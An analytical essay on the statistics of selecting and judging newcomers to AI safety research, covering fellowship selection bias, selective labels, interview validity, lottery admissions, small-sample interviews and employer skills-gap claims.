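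A claim that few people have both skills holds up better. If coding and taste are unrelated, only about 10 of 2,203 applicants would score at least 1.5 on both. A programme that selected on the sum of the two scores would accept all 10, who would make up about 8% of its 126 fellows. An employer who wants both skills would be right to say that such people are rare, though selection would have made them easier to find.

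Claims that fellows failed at a specified task hold up best. If eight out of ten fellows, given a week and a topic, can't write a plan for a project that could be finished in ten weeks, neither collider bias nor an unmeasured skill explains away their failure. Applicants would probably do no better, provided that selection didn't favour people with less taste. It could if years spent practising coding left less time to develop taste. If the two skills had a correlation of −0.3 among applicants, fellows chosen only for coding would average 0.6 standard deviations below the pool on taste, and their failures would make applicants look worse than they are. A mentor's report of failure therefore needs to include the task, the number of fellows who tried it, what counted as failure and how those fellows were selected. Teichman's sentence about taste includes none of these.

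## Do selectors find out when they are wrong?

A mentor may realize that she accepted the wrong person, because she finds out within weeks if a fellow can't plan a ten-week project. She rarely finds out whether an applicant she rejected could have planned one.

In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth published a model of how people stay confident in their poor judgement. In the model, a selector scores applicants, accepts those above a cutoff and later sees how many of them succeed. Their success rate depends on how well her scores predict performance and on how many applicants would have succeeded whoever chose them. The training, money and contacts that the programme gives them raise the rate further. Each success raises her confidence and each failure lowers it, by an amount that depends on how much that result matters to her. If successes greatly outnumber failures,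 her confidence can grow even when her scores don't predict performance at all.

Suppose a fellowship accepts 10 of 100 applicants by a method no better than chance. In any group of applicants, 80% would succeed with the fellowship's training and 30% would succeed without it.

| Group | People | Would succeed with training | Actually succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Rejected | 90 | 72 | 27 |

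Eight of the ten people the selector chose succeed, compared with 30% of those she rejected, and the training accounts for the whole difference. She sees the eight successes and concludes that she chose well, and if she looks up the people she rejected, her judgement looks even better. Any theory she has about what makes a good researcher will also seem right. If she looked for research taste, eight of the ten people she credited with it did well, and the same would be true if she had looked for coding skill.

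A skilled selector would have a better record than one who chose at random, but the difference is hard to see with only a few fellows. If her scores had a correlation of 0.3 with later performance and she accepted the top 5.7% of applicants, about 93% of her fellows would succeed. Five fellows would then all succeed 71% of the time, but the same would happen 33% of the time if they were chosen at random. A standard significance test would need about 55 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also require the success rate of people chosen at random, which fellowships don't normally measure.

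Interviews can make selectors confident before they see any outcome. In Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), *Belief in the unstructured interview*, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grades for a term. In one version, the interviewee secretly switched halfway through to a rule that made their answers to yes-or-no questions effectively random. The interviews carried on as normal, and these interviewers felt they had learned as much about the person as interviewers who heard honest answers. Across all versions, predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual grades, compared with 0.61 when the same students predicted the grades of someone they hadn't interviewed. A mentor discussing a research project knows much more about her subject than a student guessing grades, so her interviews may well be more accurate,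 but her feeling that she got to know the applicant is poor evidence of that accuracy.

### The selective labels problem

Economists and computer scientists call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a statistical model learns from. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) formalized the problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) worked through it for bail decisions. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for trial.

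*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem in terms of probabilities. A programme wants to know P(success | application), the chance that someone with a given application would succeed. Its records of past fellows give only P(success | application, accepted), the chance for someone with that application whom a selector also liked. The older medical name for this problem is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they decide to test, so a test's accuracy estimated from those patients can be wrong for everyone else.

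The problem is worse when the selector knows something that isn't in the records, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also discusses. Suppose two applicants have identical CVs and test scores, and a mentor interviews both and accepts one. If the accepted applicant does well, someone who has only the CVs and scores can't tell whether the rejected one would have done equally well or whether the mentor heard something worrying in that applicant's interview.

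Statisticians have proposed ways around this problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests trusting humans when they consistently agree, so a model would treat people whom every selector rejects as likely failures. This doesn't help someone who wants to know whether those rejections were right. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreements between selectors instead. If a strict and a lenient selector see similar applicants, the results of the people the lenient one accepts show how some of those the strict one rejects would have done. MATS's streams choose by different rules, but applicants decide which streams to apply to, so two streams may see quite different people. Even in better conditions, an exact answer requires assumptions that the paper calls overly strong.

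### Rejected applicants who got in

Occasionally an institution has to admit people it rejected. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected all 50, largely because of the impressions they made in interviews where each interviewer asked whatever he or she liked. DeVaul and colleagues (1987) compared them with the students the school had originally accepted. According to Dana and colleagues' summary, the two groups did not differ meaningfully in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honours by the end of medical training and one postgraduate year. The clinical ratings covered dealing with patients, supervisors and teams, as Dana explained in GBH's *job interviews are ineffective or worse harmful* (2017), so they included the people skills one might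 expect an interview to reveal.

Both groups had the same training, so this comparison avoids the problem with looking up rejected applicants. But the 50 had already met the school's academic standard for an interview, so their results count against the interviews and can't be used to judge people who fell below that standard. The group is also small. If 40 of the 50 had done well on some measure, the true rate for such applicants could still have been anywhere from 67% to 89%.

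A study of applicants to Yale's medical school had a similar result. It compared 24 people who turned down an offer from Yale with 27 who attended the same schools after Yale interviewed and rejected them. Yale's decisions were unrelated to how well they did. But all 27 had gotten into another medical school, so they were probably stronger than most of the people Yale rejected.

The Netherlands provides a better test, because applicants who failed a medical school's selection automatically entered a lottery for other places, with better odds for those with higher school grades. Vos, Wouters and colleagues followed four intakes at an Amsterdam medical school in *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (2019). The school first assessed applicants on a portfolio of activities and a statement of motivation, then gave those who passed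 five multiple-choice tests.

| How students got in | Students | Degree in three years | Degree in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the selection | 416 | 64.2% | 81.5% | 7.5% |
| Failed the tests, won the lottery | 57 | 50.9% | 78.9% | 3.5% |
| Failed on the portfolio, won the lottery | 169 | 57.4% | 80.5% | 8.3% |
| Withdrew at the portfolio stage, won the lottery | 42 | 42.9% | 71.4% | 16.7% |
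| Entered only the lottery | 366 | 51.6% | 74.3% | 9.3% |

Vos and colleagues found no significant difference between selected and rejected students on any measure, but this doesn't show that the selection was useless. Selected students were 13 percentage points more likely to finish in three years than students who had failed the tests. With only 57 people in the second group, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 27 points. By the fourth year, the gap had shrunk to under three points.

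The clearest difference was between selected students and people who had entered only the lottery. Vos and colleagues suggest that weaker students avoided a demanding selection process when they had an easier way in. If the same is true of alignment fellowships, a long application form deters some weaker applicants before anyone reads the answers. This may work less well for fellowships, because the Dutch applicants were mostly about 19, while some newcomers to alignment have jobs and children that leave them little time for forms.

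Interviews may also be better at catching serious weaknesses than at ranking good candidates. *Comparison of communication skills between medical students admitted after interviews* covers 187 students at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. Students admitted after an interview had about a third the odds of being poor communicators as those admitted on academic merit alone, but the two groups' scores were similar overall. The study included only admitted students, so it can't show how rejected interviewees would have done.

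The case closest to an alignment fellowship comes from Yale's effective altruism group, a student society for people who want to do as much good as possible. Its organisers interviewed between 22 and 40 applicants for each round of an introductory fellowship and admitted about 15. They noticed that some people who had barely got in later became very involved, so they compared fellows' interview scores with how engaged they became in the group. The correlations over four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

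Each round was tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the first ran from −0.75 to 0.50. Combining the four rounds gives a correlation of about −0.04, with an interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.30, so a moderate relation is possible among those admitted. It could be stronger among everyone interviewed, since collider bias and range restriction both apply. Readers raised both objections, and the organisers replied that they had admitted most applicants in the spring rounds. Those rounds had correlations of −0.23 and 0.01, so range restriction probably isn't the main reason the correlations are low.

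The organisers then admitted everyone they interviewed in the next round and planned to repeat the analysis on the full group. Looking up past rejects would have been misleading, because the fellowship itself draws people into the group, much as the training does in the Einhorn and Hogarth model. The organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who had ever become involved, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Engagement is also quite different from research ability, so an alignment mentor can't use the Yale figures to judge whether her own interviews work.

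### Exceptions at MATS

In summer 2026, MATS advanced some applicants to mentor review who hadn't qualified on their composite scores. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with other applicants in the empirical track.

| Group | People | On a stream's ranked list | Average composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at mentor review | 791 | 147 (19%) | 2.46 |
| Advanced for top coding-test scores | 14 | 5 (36%) | 2.55 |
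| Neel Nanda's trainees who failed central review | 14 | 8 (57%) | 2.12 |
| Advanced on a recommendation to a stream other than Nanda's | 118 | 13 (11%) | 2.25 |
| Lowest composites among those advanced normally | 14 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Other people central review rejected | 892 | 0 | 1.78 |

The analysis concludes that advancing people for their coding scores "added clear value", because streams ranked 36% of those people and none of the 14 with the lowest composites. But those 14 are a strange comparison group, since their composites averaged 0.06, while even the rejected applicants averaged 1.78. The most likely explanation is that some of their scores were missing and were counted as zero. The analysis also contradicts itself by giving the cutoff as 0.00 and then describing Nanda's trainees, who averaged 2.12, as clearly below it.

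It is fairer to compare the coding group with everyone at mentor review, 19% of whom were ranked by streams. If the group had that same chance, five or more of its 14 members would make a ranked list about one time in ten. Their average composite was also slightly higher than the average for everyone at that stage, so it's unclear why they needed an exception. They don't seem to be people whom the composite had badly underrated.

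Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is the mentor who ran his own selection alongside the central one. Streams ranked 8 of his 14 trainees who had failed central review and 5 of the 9 who had passed, which is almost the same rate. This could mean that the review missed something important about these people, or that Nanda, who had already chosen and trained them, did much of the ranking himself. If he did, the similar rates could reflect his earlier judgement and wouldn't show that the central review was wrong.

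The 118 people who advanced on other recommendations are a larger group. Their composites were below average and streams ranked them less often than average, which slightly favours the composite. Even so, streams wanted 13 people who would not have advanced on the composite alone.

None of the 892 rejected applicants was ranked, and the analysis uses that zero rate as a floor for comparison. But most of them could not have been ranked, because central review stopped them before streams could consider them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty in judging AI systems that might take over human decisions, since the data come from the decisions that people want to improve.

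Every figure in the table also records another selector's opinion. A place on a ranked list shows that a stream wanted someone, and the stream could be wrong too. A better test would compare how the exceptions and the other fellows performed during the programme, which ended in August.

### Feedback that does arrive

Selectors can sometimes learn that they were wrong to reject someone. Alignment research is a small field, and a mentor may come across a good paper by someone she rejected, or see their name on a competitor's staff page. Rejected applicants also reapply. *Career Decisions of Unaccepted Applicants to Medical School* describes a survey of Americans who failed to get into medical school for 1971–72. Most of the 1,933 who replied had reapplied, and 27% had got in somewhere by 1973, though successful applicants may have been more likely to reply. When MATS's streams ranked people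 who had applied before, they may sometimes have corrected an earlier mistake, but in other cases the applicant had probably improved.

Feedback about rejected applicants is hard to interpret. MATS made no offer to 2,077 of its summer applicants. If 1% of them go on to write an important paper, many mentors could hear of one of those roughly 21 people even if the selection was excellent. It is equally hard to tell whether the programme was right to reject an applicant who publishes nothing, because she might have succeeded with a mentor. Rejected applicants who succeed without the programme are more informative, but a mentor needs to know how common they are to estimate how often her programme is wrong.

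The person who made the decision may also never hear the news. Most MATS mentors never saw the applications rejected in the central stages, so they would have no reason to think of those applicants as people they had missed. A hiring manager who spent a minute on a CV two years ago is unlikely to remember the name. MATS and employers could check their records for such cases, but they would have to do so deliberately.

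### Accepting a few people by lottery

A programme could learn much more by giving a few places by lottery to applicants just below its cutoff. Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would show how much the programme helps people. Comparing the winners with the normally accepted fellows would show how much selection adds, because both groups would have had the same training. The mentors who score the fellows shouldn't know who came in by lottery, since knowing could affect their scores.

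If the selector whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance had 126 places, as MATS had, she could reserve 12 of them for a random draw among the next 126 applicants. About 91% of the fellows drawn would succeed, compared with 93% of the others. The lottery would displace only the 12 lowest-ranked people who would otherwise have got in, about 92% of whom would have succeeded, so she would lose little more than a tenth of one successful fellow per cohort.

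A lottery with twelve people could show that a hiring manager is badly wrong about the people she turns away, but not that she is slightly wrong. If she believes that half the people just below her cutoff would fail, she should expect 10 or more of the 12 to succeed only about 2% of the time. If their true success rate is 91%, that will happen about 90% of the time. Detecting a gap of two or three percentage points between borderline fellows and the others would take more than a thousand people in each group.

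The loss is proportionally larger if a programme mainly wants exceptional researchers. If only 5% of applicants would reach that standard after training, then with the same correlation, about 10% of the borderline fellows would reach it, compared with 11% of the 12 people they displaced. The lottery would again lose an average of just over a tenth of a person, but from an expected 17 or 18 exceptional researchers instead of about 117 successful fellows. A mentor with a weak fellow also loses ten weeks of supervision, and a displaced applicant loses a place that the programme thought she deserved. Fellowships with unfilled places could run a lottery without displacing anyone, although they would still need money and willing mentors.

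Programmes could also consider applicants who aren't borderline. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) argues that always choosing the candidates who look best is inefficient, because it ignores what an employer would learn from the others. One method it describes adds a bonus to a candidate's score when her background is unusual among past applicants. An official with 20 years in public health might get a large bonus from a fellowship that has mostly accepted recent computer science graduates. But a programme that accepted everyone with a large enough bonus would have no similar rejected applicants to compare them with, so it would still need to choose among these high-bonus applicants by lot.

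## What can twenty or forty interviews establish?

Interviewing 23 managers is a good way to discover views that some managers hold, but it gives a poor estimate of how common those views are. Suppose 10% of hiring managers in AI safety think newcomers write badly, and an interviewer picks 23 managers at random. If everyone who holds this view mentions it, the interviewer has about a 91% chance (1 − 0.9²³) of hearing it at least once.

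| Managers who hold the view | Chance that at least one of 23 mentions it | Average number who mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 1 |
| 10% | 91% | 2 |
| 20% | 99% | 5 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 11 or 12 |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 21 |

In twenty or forty interviews, an interviewer is almost as likely to hear a complaint at least once if one manager in ten shares it as if nine in ten do, so hearing it is very weak evidence that it is common.

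A count would be more informative, though still imprecise. If 12 of the 23 complained about writing, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all managers would run from about 33% to 71%. With 21 out of 40, it would run from 38% to 67%, and a margin of error of five percentage points would require about 385 interviews. These intervals would be slightly narrower because AI safety is a small field. If it had only 100 hiring managers, the interval for 12 out of 23 would be about 35% to 69%.

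The closest MATS came to such a count in late 2025 was to report that a majority of technical organisations expected Connectors, who develop new ideas, to become more valuable. If that majority was 8 out of 15, the true share among all technical organisations could be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

### What small samples do well

Researchers often stop interviewing when new interviews no longer produce new ideas, a point they call saturation. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tested how soon this happens. They used 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria about how honestly people answer questions on sex. They gave each idea a code and recorded when it first appeared. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them within the first six interviews and 100 within the first twelve. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more.

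Twelve interviews were less reliable for judging which ideas were common. Of the 31 codes that came up often in the first twelve interviews, five were no longer common after all 60. The coverage figures are also somewhat too high, as Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) point out in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. They compare the ideas found so far with those found by the end of the study, so every study reaches 100% by its last interview, even if another interview would have added new ideas.

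Later tests mostly agree with the 2006 result. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) found that studies typically reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews. But 18 of the 22 data sets it reviewed came from fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease. Guest, Namey and Chen found that 12 to 16 interviews with a more varied group of women in Kenya and South Africa covered only about 70–75% of the ideas that eventually came up.

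The people MATS interviewed were even more varied, coming from AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, funders and government. If MATS had divided its 23 interviews evenly among these six groups, each would have had about four. If 10% of a group holds a view, four randomly chosen interviewees have only a 34% chance of including someone who holds it. The list of skill gaps could therefore easily be incomplete, especially for governance, where MATS held fewer interviews.

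An open conversation can also miss views that the interviewee holds. Guest and colleagues warn that people may not mention something that matters to them. A manager who spends an hour talking about research taste may also think newcomers write badly, without mentioning it. If 12 of 23 managers bring up a problem unprompted, more than 12 may agree that it exists.

Understanding what people mean takes more interviews than listing what they mention. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, recommend at least 9 interviews for a list of themes and 24 for the range of meanings within each one. They also warn that shallow interviews reach saturation quickly. If every manager says "research taste" and the interviewer never asks for an example, the answers will soon sound the same, even though one manager may mean choosing a good question and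 another knowing when to abandon a failing project.

Small samples are particularly useful for finding exceptions. MATS reported that some large organisations had enough capacity to grow but couldn't, because internal rules limited headcount. One reliable witness is enough to establish that this happens, and therefore that a shortage of supervisors doesn't explain every unfilled job. In the interviews, organisations also disagreed about how to assess candidates. Some found three-month fellowships too short, while others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess four or five times as many people.

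Some researchers object to applying probability to interviews at all. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, published a tool that calculates how many interviews a study needs. For example, 29 interviews with randomly chosen people give an 80% chance of hearing, at least twice, a view that 10% of people hold. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, replied that this logic doesn't suit exploratory research. Few interviewers choose people at random, either. These are good reasons not to plan an exploratory study around the tool. But exploratory interviews can't support reading "managers say newcomers lack taste" as "most managers say so", because that is a claim about numbers.

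### Managers who share the same errors

If 80% of managers think newcomers lack taste, a large random sample will show that 80% think so, whether they came to think so from supervising fellows or all read it in the same blog post. But where the belief came from matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether newcomers really lack taste.

When several people estimate the same thing, their individual errors partly cancel out, but the errors they share don't. Suppose the managers' errors are all about the same size, and r is the correlation between any two managers' errors. Then n managers provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

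effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | 23 managers | 40 managers | Unlimited managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 40 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If managers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, interviewing 23 managers is about as informative as interviewing 3 whose errors are independent, and interviewing 17 more adds almost nothing. Suppose each manager rates newcomers' taste out of ten, and a typical rating is off by 2 points. The average of 23 ratings would typically be off by about 0.4 points if the errors were independent, but by about 1.15 points with a correlation of 0.3. Even a thousand managers would reduce that only to 1.1.

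The 0.3 is an illustration. To measure the real correlation, someone could ask many managers a question with a known answer, such as how a cohort scored on a test, and see whether their answers tended to be wrong in the same direction.

Interviewees' answers are probably somewhat correlated. MATS found that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on endorsements from colleagues they trust, so a manager's impression of a newcomer may be partly a colleague's. Managers may also have had the same mentors and employers. Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, according to a guess in the spring 2026 review of posts about hiring, so many organisations depend on the same funder. And anyone MATS interviewed in late 2025 could have read its 2024 report on the same subject.

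Teichman also conducted and analysed all 23 interviews himself. If he tended to interpret vague remarks about independence as remarks about taste, that would affect his analysis of every interview. More interviews wouldn't correct this, but a second person could check his interpretation by coding the same notes separately.

Guest and colleagues describe a more optimistic theory from Romney, Batchelder and Weller (1986), who calculated that as few as four people can give very accurate answers about a subject they know extremely well. The theory assumes that people answer independently, which Guest and colleagues suggest ensuring by interviewing them separately and in private. This stops one manager from copying another's answer during the interview, but it doesn't remove the influence of years spent working together and reading the same posts.

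### How many separate sources there are

The spring 2026 review warns that most of its information comes from a few people and organisations that publish a lot. Its section on grantmaking draws mainly on people at Coefficient Giving, and the rest draws mainly on MATS and Ryan Kidd, who guided the 2024 and 2025 MATS reports. The 2025 report updates the 2024 one and uses the same categories of researcher.

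The 2025 report and the 2026 review both describe a shortage of senior researchers, but they are not two independent sources, because the review relies largely on the same 23 interviews as the report. The review also cites BlueDot's separate conversations with hiring managers, which add some evidence, even if some of the interviewees were the same. Kidd and the two people who interviewed organisations about generalist hiring commented on the review before it came out. Their feedback probably removed some mistakes, but it also made the review less independent of its sources.

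In a small field, separate rounds of interviews are likely to include some of the same people. If MATS had picked its 23 interviewees at random from a pool of 100 people, and Kairos and Constellation had picked their 30 or so leaders at random from the same pool, about seven people would have been in both rounds. The real overlap could be larger, because the interviewers in both rounds were looking for prominent people.

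The evidence on generalists includes a better example of confirmation. Two people who did eight interviews about generalist hiring learned of the Kairos and Constellation report only when they were finishing their own. Both reports describe difficulty finding experienced generalists. The agreement isn't fully independent, because the pair had already read more than 15 other sources and expected to find a shortage. But they also published one leader's account of having no such problem.

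### How much agreement is worth

The strength of a manager's report as evidence of a gap depends on how likely she would be to report the gap if it didn't exist. The likelihood ratio measures that strength by dividing the probability that she reports the gap if it exists by the probability that she reports it if it doesn't.

Suppose a manager would report a gap in taste 90% of the time if the gap existed and 70% of the time if it didn't. The 70% is invented but plausible, because the interviewer has asked her what newcomers lack, and most employers would like juniors to need less guidance. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. For someone who started at even odds, her report multiplies the odds by 1.29, which raises the probability of a gap from 50% to only 56%.

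If 23 independent managers all reported the gap, the odds would be 1.29 to the 23rd power, or about 320 to 1. If shared errors made their reports worth only three independent ones, the odds would be roughly 2 to 1, a probability of about 68%. If all 23 were repeating the same blog post, the probability could stay near 56%.

Even if a large majority of managers reported a gap, their answers could be evidence against it. With these probabilities, about 21 of 23 independent managers would report a real gap, and about 16 would report one that didn't exist. If 16 reported a gap, the odds would be about 39 to 1 against it being real, and at least 19 would have to report it for their answers to be evidence that it was. The threshold depends on the invented figures, but the missing counts matter because most managers might mention taste even if newcomers had plenty of it.

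Better questions could make the answers more informative. An interviewer could ask managers to rank ten skills from strongest to weakest, so they couldn't call all ten lacking. She could also ask what each manager's last three fellows did when they had to choose a project. A manager with capable fellows would then find it harder to give the usual answer.

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a novice should decide which experts to trust. He suggested looking at the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and how people qualified to assess experts rate them.

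Goldman argued that a second expert adds nothing if he would repeat the first expert's opinion whether or not it was true. His agreement is evidence only if he would be less likely to agree if the first expert were wrong. Suppose one manager has reported a gap in taste, and a colleague would agree with her 95% of the time if the gap were real and 90% of the time if it weren't. His agreement raises the probability that the gap is real only from 56% to 58%. Agreement from an independent manager as reliable as the first would raise it to 62%.

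However, a manager who hears from a colleague that newcomers lack taste can still add evidence by agreeing, if she compares the claim with her own fellows and is willing to disagree. Agreement between managers who usually disagree about research is also more convincing, because they are less likely to have borrowed each other's opinions.

The managers' arguments are sometimes more useful than their agreement. MATS reported that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically, which leaves their teams with badly structured code to rewrite. A newcomer can test this claim on her own code by asking an experienced engineer to review it. The claim about taste comes with a definition but no similar account of what goes wrong, so she has to rely more on the managers' authority. Other people's ratings of these managers help less, because the people best placed to judge them mostly work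 in the same small field. Interests also matter, since some of the organisations that publish these reports run training programmes. The remaining evidence to consider is the managers' track record.

### Forecasts nobody has checked

A reader asked how well MATS's 2024 findings had held up, worried that the expected jobs for Connectors and for Amplifiers, who manage people and projects, might never appear. MATS hadn't "expressly" assessed this, but Teichman's impression was that such predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change", and he suggested checking again in two years.

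He may well be right, but his impression isn't a test of the 2024 report's predictions. The report mostly described what organisations wanted at the time, and its interviewees didn't agree about future needs. To test it, someone would have to decide which of its statements were predictions and what would have counted as a failure.

The 2025 report has clearer forecasts. Organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable, and demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years. But the report doesn't define demand or name the employers it covers. If the number of junior jobs rose while their share of all vacancies fell, supporters and critics of the forecast could both claim to have been right.

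A checkable version might read: "At the end of 2025, these 20 named organisations asked applicants to propose their own research agenda for 20% of technical research vacancies. By the end of 2027, they will do so for at least 30%. Probability: 70%." These figures are invented, but archived job adverts could supply a real starting point. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails, while always saying 50% scores 0.25.

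This forecast would test whether managers can predict what employers will ask for, not whether newcomers lack taste. Managers could also make it come true by changing their own adverts. A forecast about skill would need a work test. For example, managers could predict that fewer than 30% of applicants to a named programme in 2027 will write a project plan that graders think could be finished in ten weeks. The graders shouldn't know what the managers predicted.

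One correct forecast would be weak evidence of good judgement. A forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance should see about seven of them happen, but someone tossing a coin would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. An 80% chance of telling the two apart would require about 37 unrelated forecasts. If each round of interviews produced ten forecasts, MATS and the other organisations that hold these interviews could together reach that number in four rounds.

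## What do organisations gain from reporting a shortage?

American employers have complained for decades that applicants lack skills. *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages and Skill Mismatches* (Cappelli, 2014) found very little evidence for these complaints and a wide range of evidence against them. Cappelli argued that a real shortage should push wages up, but the complaints rested mainly on surveys of employers. Many American workers also had more education than their jobs required.

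The surveys had obvious problems. The staffing firm Manpower reported that 14% of American employers had difficulty filling jobs in 2010 and 52% in 2011, although the labour market had barely changed. In 2013 the ten hardest jobs to fill included labourer and driver, which need little or no training. Almost 20% of employers said applicants wouldn't accept the pay on offer, but only 5% planned to raise it. In a survey by a computing trade association, 93% of employers reported a skills gap, yet 90% said they were at least moderately close to having the skills they wanted.

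Cappelli offered three possible explanations for the complaints. One is self-interest, since technology firms wanted more visas for foreign workers and consultants sold solutions to the shortages they announced. Another is that hiring really had become harder, because employees left sooner and firms promoted fewer people from within. The last is that employers had come to want very specific combinations of skills. When Cappelli looked at adverts for one type of machinist, every job had a requirement that none of the others had. In the last two cases managers are reporting a real difficulty, but their own firms have partly caused it.

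Donovan, Stoll and colleagues (2022) were more cautious in *Skills Gaps*, a report from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. They concluded that broad economic data neither showed nor ruled out a widespread skills mismatch, and that there was more agreement about shortages in particular fields, such as cybersecurity. They warned that employer surveys often fall below research standards and may not be impartial. An employer group that wants the government to pay for more training has a reason to blame missing skills even when other explanations are possible.

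People who believe the skills gap is real have a reasonable reply. The economist James Bessen wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in August 2014 that a worldwide scheme by thousands of managers to manipulate public opinion "seems far-fetched" (quoted in Downes, *Employers Aren't Just Whining*). He pointed to wages, which had risen much faster for the top 10% of workers than for the median worker since the 1980s. He also noted that pay and jobs in nursing had both grown for decades (quoted in Chemjobber, *Hmmmm*, 2014). He added that many new skills are learned on the job, so only some workers in an occupation have them. Average pay could therefore hide a shortage of those workers.

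Wages are better evidence of a shortage than complaints, because raising them costs the employer money. Cappelli's argument doesn't depend on employers coordinating their complaints. As he points out, any manager finds it easier to fault the candidates than her own hiring practices, and thousands of managers could do that separately.

Other defences are weaker. Fortune (2014) saw "some truth" in Cappelli's argument but noted that job openings had reached a 13-year high while unemployment was still unusually high. As Donovan and colleagues explain, such figures don't show whether a job is open because skills are scarce or because the pay is poor. The Progressive Policy Institute (2019) relied partly on a survey of worried executives and on the head of a trade association for technology staffing firms, who blamed slow job growth entirely on a lack of qualified workers. Sceptics have interests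 too. Cappelli describes a dispute over technology workers in which unions partly funded the think tank that doubted the shortage, and technology employers funded the one that said it was real.

### Standards rise when applicants are plentiful

Employers' requirements also depend on how many people are looking for work. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2015), in *Upskilling*, studied 13.5 million American job adverts from 2007, 2010 and 2012, covering 73 occupations such as medical assistant and construction manager. When local unemployment was one percentage point higher, the share of adverts requiring a bachelor's degree was 0.5 points higher, and the share requiring at least two years' experience was 0.8 points higher. The pattern held even among adverts from the same firm for the same job title.

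High unemployment could coincide with other changes that raise requirements, so they also looked at soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. Between 200,000 and 300,000 veterans entered the American workforce each year from 2009 to 2012, for reasons unrelated to local economies. Requirements rose significantly in the states and occupations that gained the most veterans. For example, they rose for logisticians, many of whom are veterans, but not for occupational therapy assistants, few of whom are.

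In the published version, Modestino and colleagues (2020) estimated that the growing number of unemployed workers explained 18% to 25% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010, so most of the rise had other causes. Using 82.5 million adverts, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016) showed in *Downskilling* that requirements fell as the job market recovered from 2010 to 2014. They estimated that this fall undid much of the earlier rise.

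Nobody seems to have tested this in alignment, but there too many people apply for few places. Suppose an organisation hires 10 people from 50 applicants one year and 10 from 500 the next, and the two groups are equally good on average. The share it rejects rises from 80% to 98%. An applicant who is better than 90% of the others would be hired in the first year but rejected in the second. If the hiring manager counts only applicants above her cutoff as "ready", she will say that far more newcomers fall short than before. She would still reject 98% if all 500 had improved by the same amount.

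A high standard can also leave a job unfilled. *Rethinking the skills gap*, a review of research on mismatches between workers and jobs, gives the example of an organisation that wants junior staff but insists on several years' related experience. The organisation may then report a shortage of juniors that its own advert created. The review describes mismatch as an important cause of unemployment and lost output, but warns that expensive training programmes won't help if employers are screening out people who could do the work.

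### What alignment organisations could gain

Several alignment organisations would benefit if people believed there was a shortage, and the benefit depends on what they say is missing. There is no public evidence that any alignment organisation has deliberately exaggerated a shortage.

An employer saves money if newcomers arrive already trained. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 suggested that training programmes should give fellows access to large codebases and shared computing clusters, place governance fellows in congressional offices and agencies, and provide each fellow with a structured evaluation from a mentor. These changes would make hiring cheaper or safer for employers, while fellowships, their funders and the fellows would bear most of the cost. Employers in other fields often say they can't afford to train people whom competitors will then hire away, and small alignment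 organisations could reasonably have the same worry. But MATS was asking how programmes like its own could prepare people better, so it was bound to hear suggestions for programmes. Some employers also train beginners themselves, as Anthropic does through its fellowship.

Reporting a shortage can also attract applicants. A larger pool gives an employer more choice, and the applicants do most of the extra work. But this motive explains only some kinds of complaint. A manager who wanted as many applications as possible might say that the field urgently needs more researchers, but would have little reason to say that newcomers lack research taste, since that may discourage people from applying.

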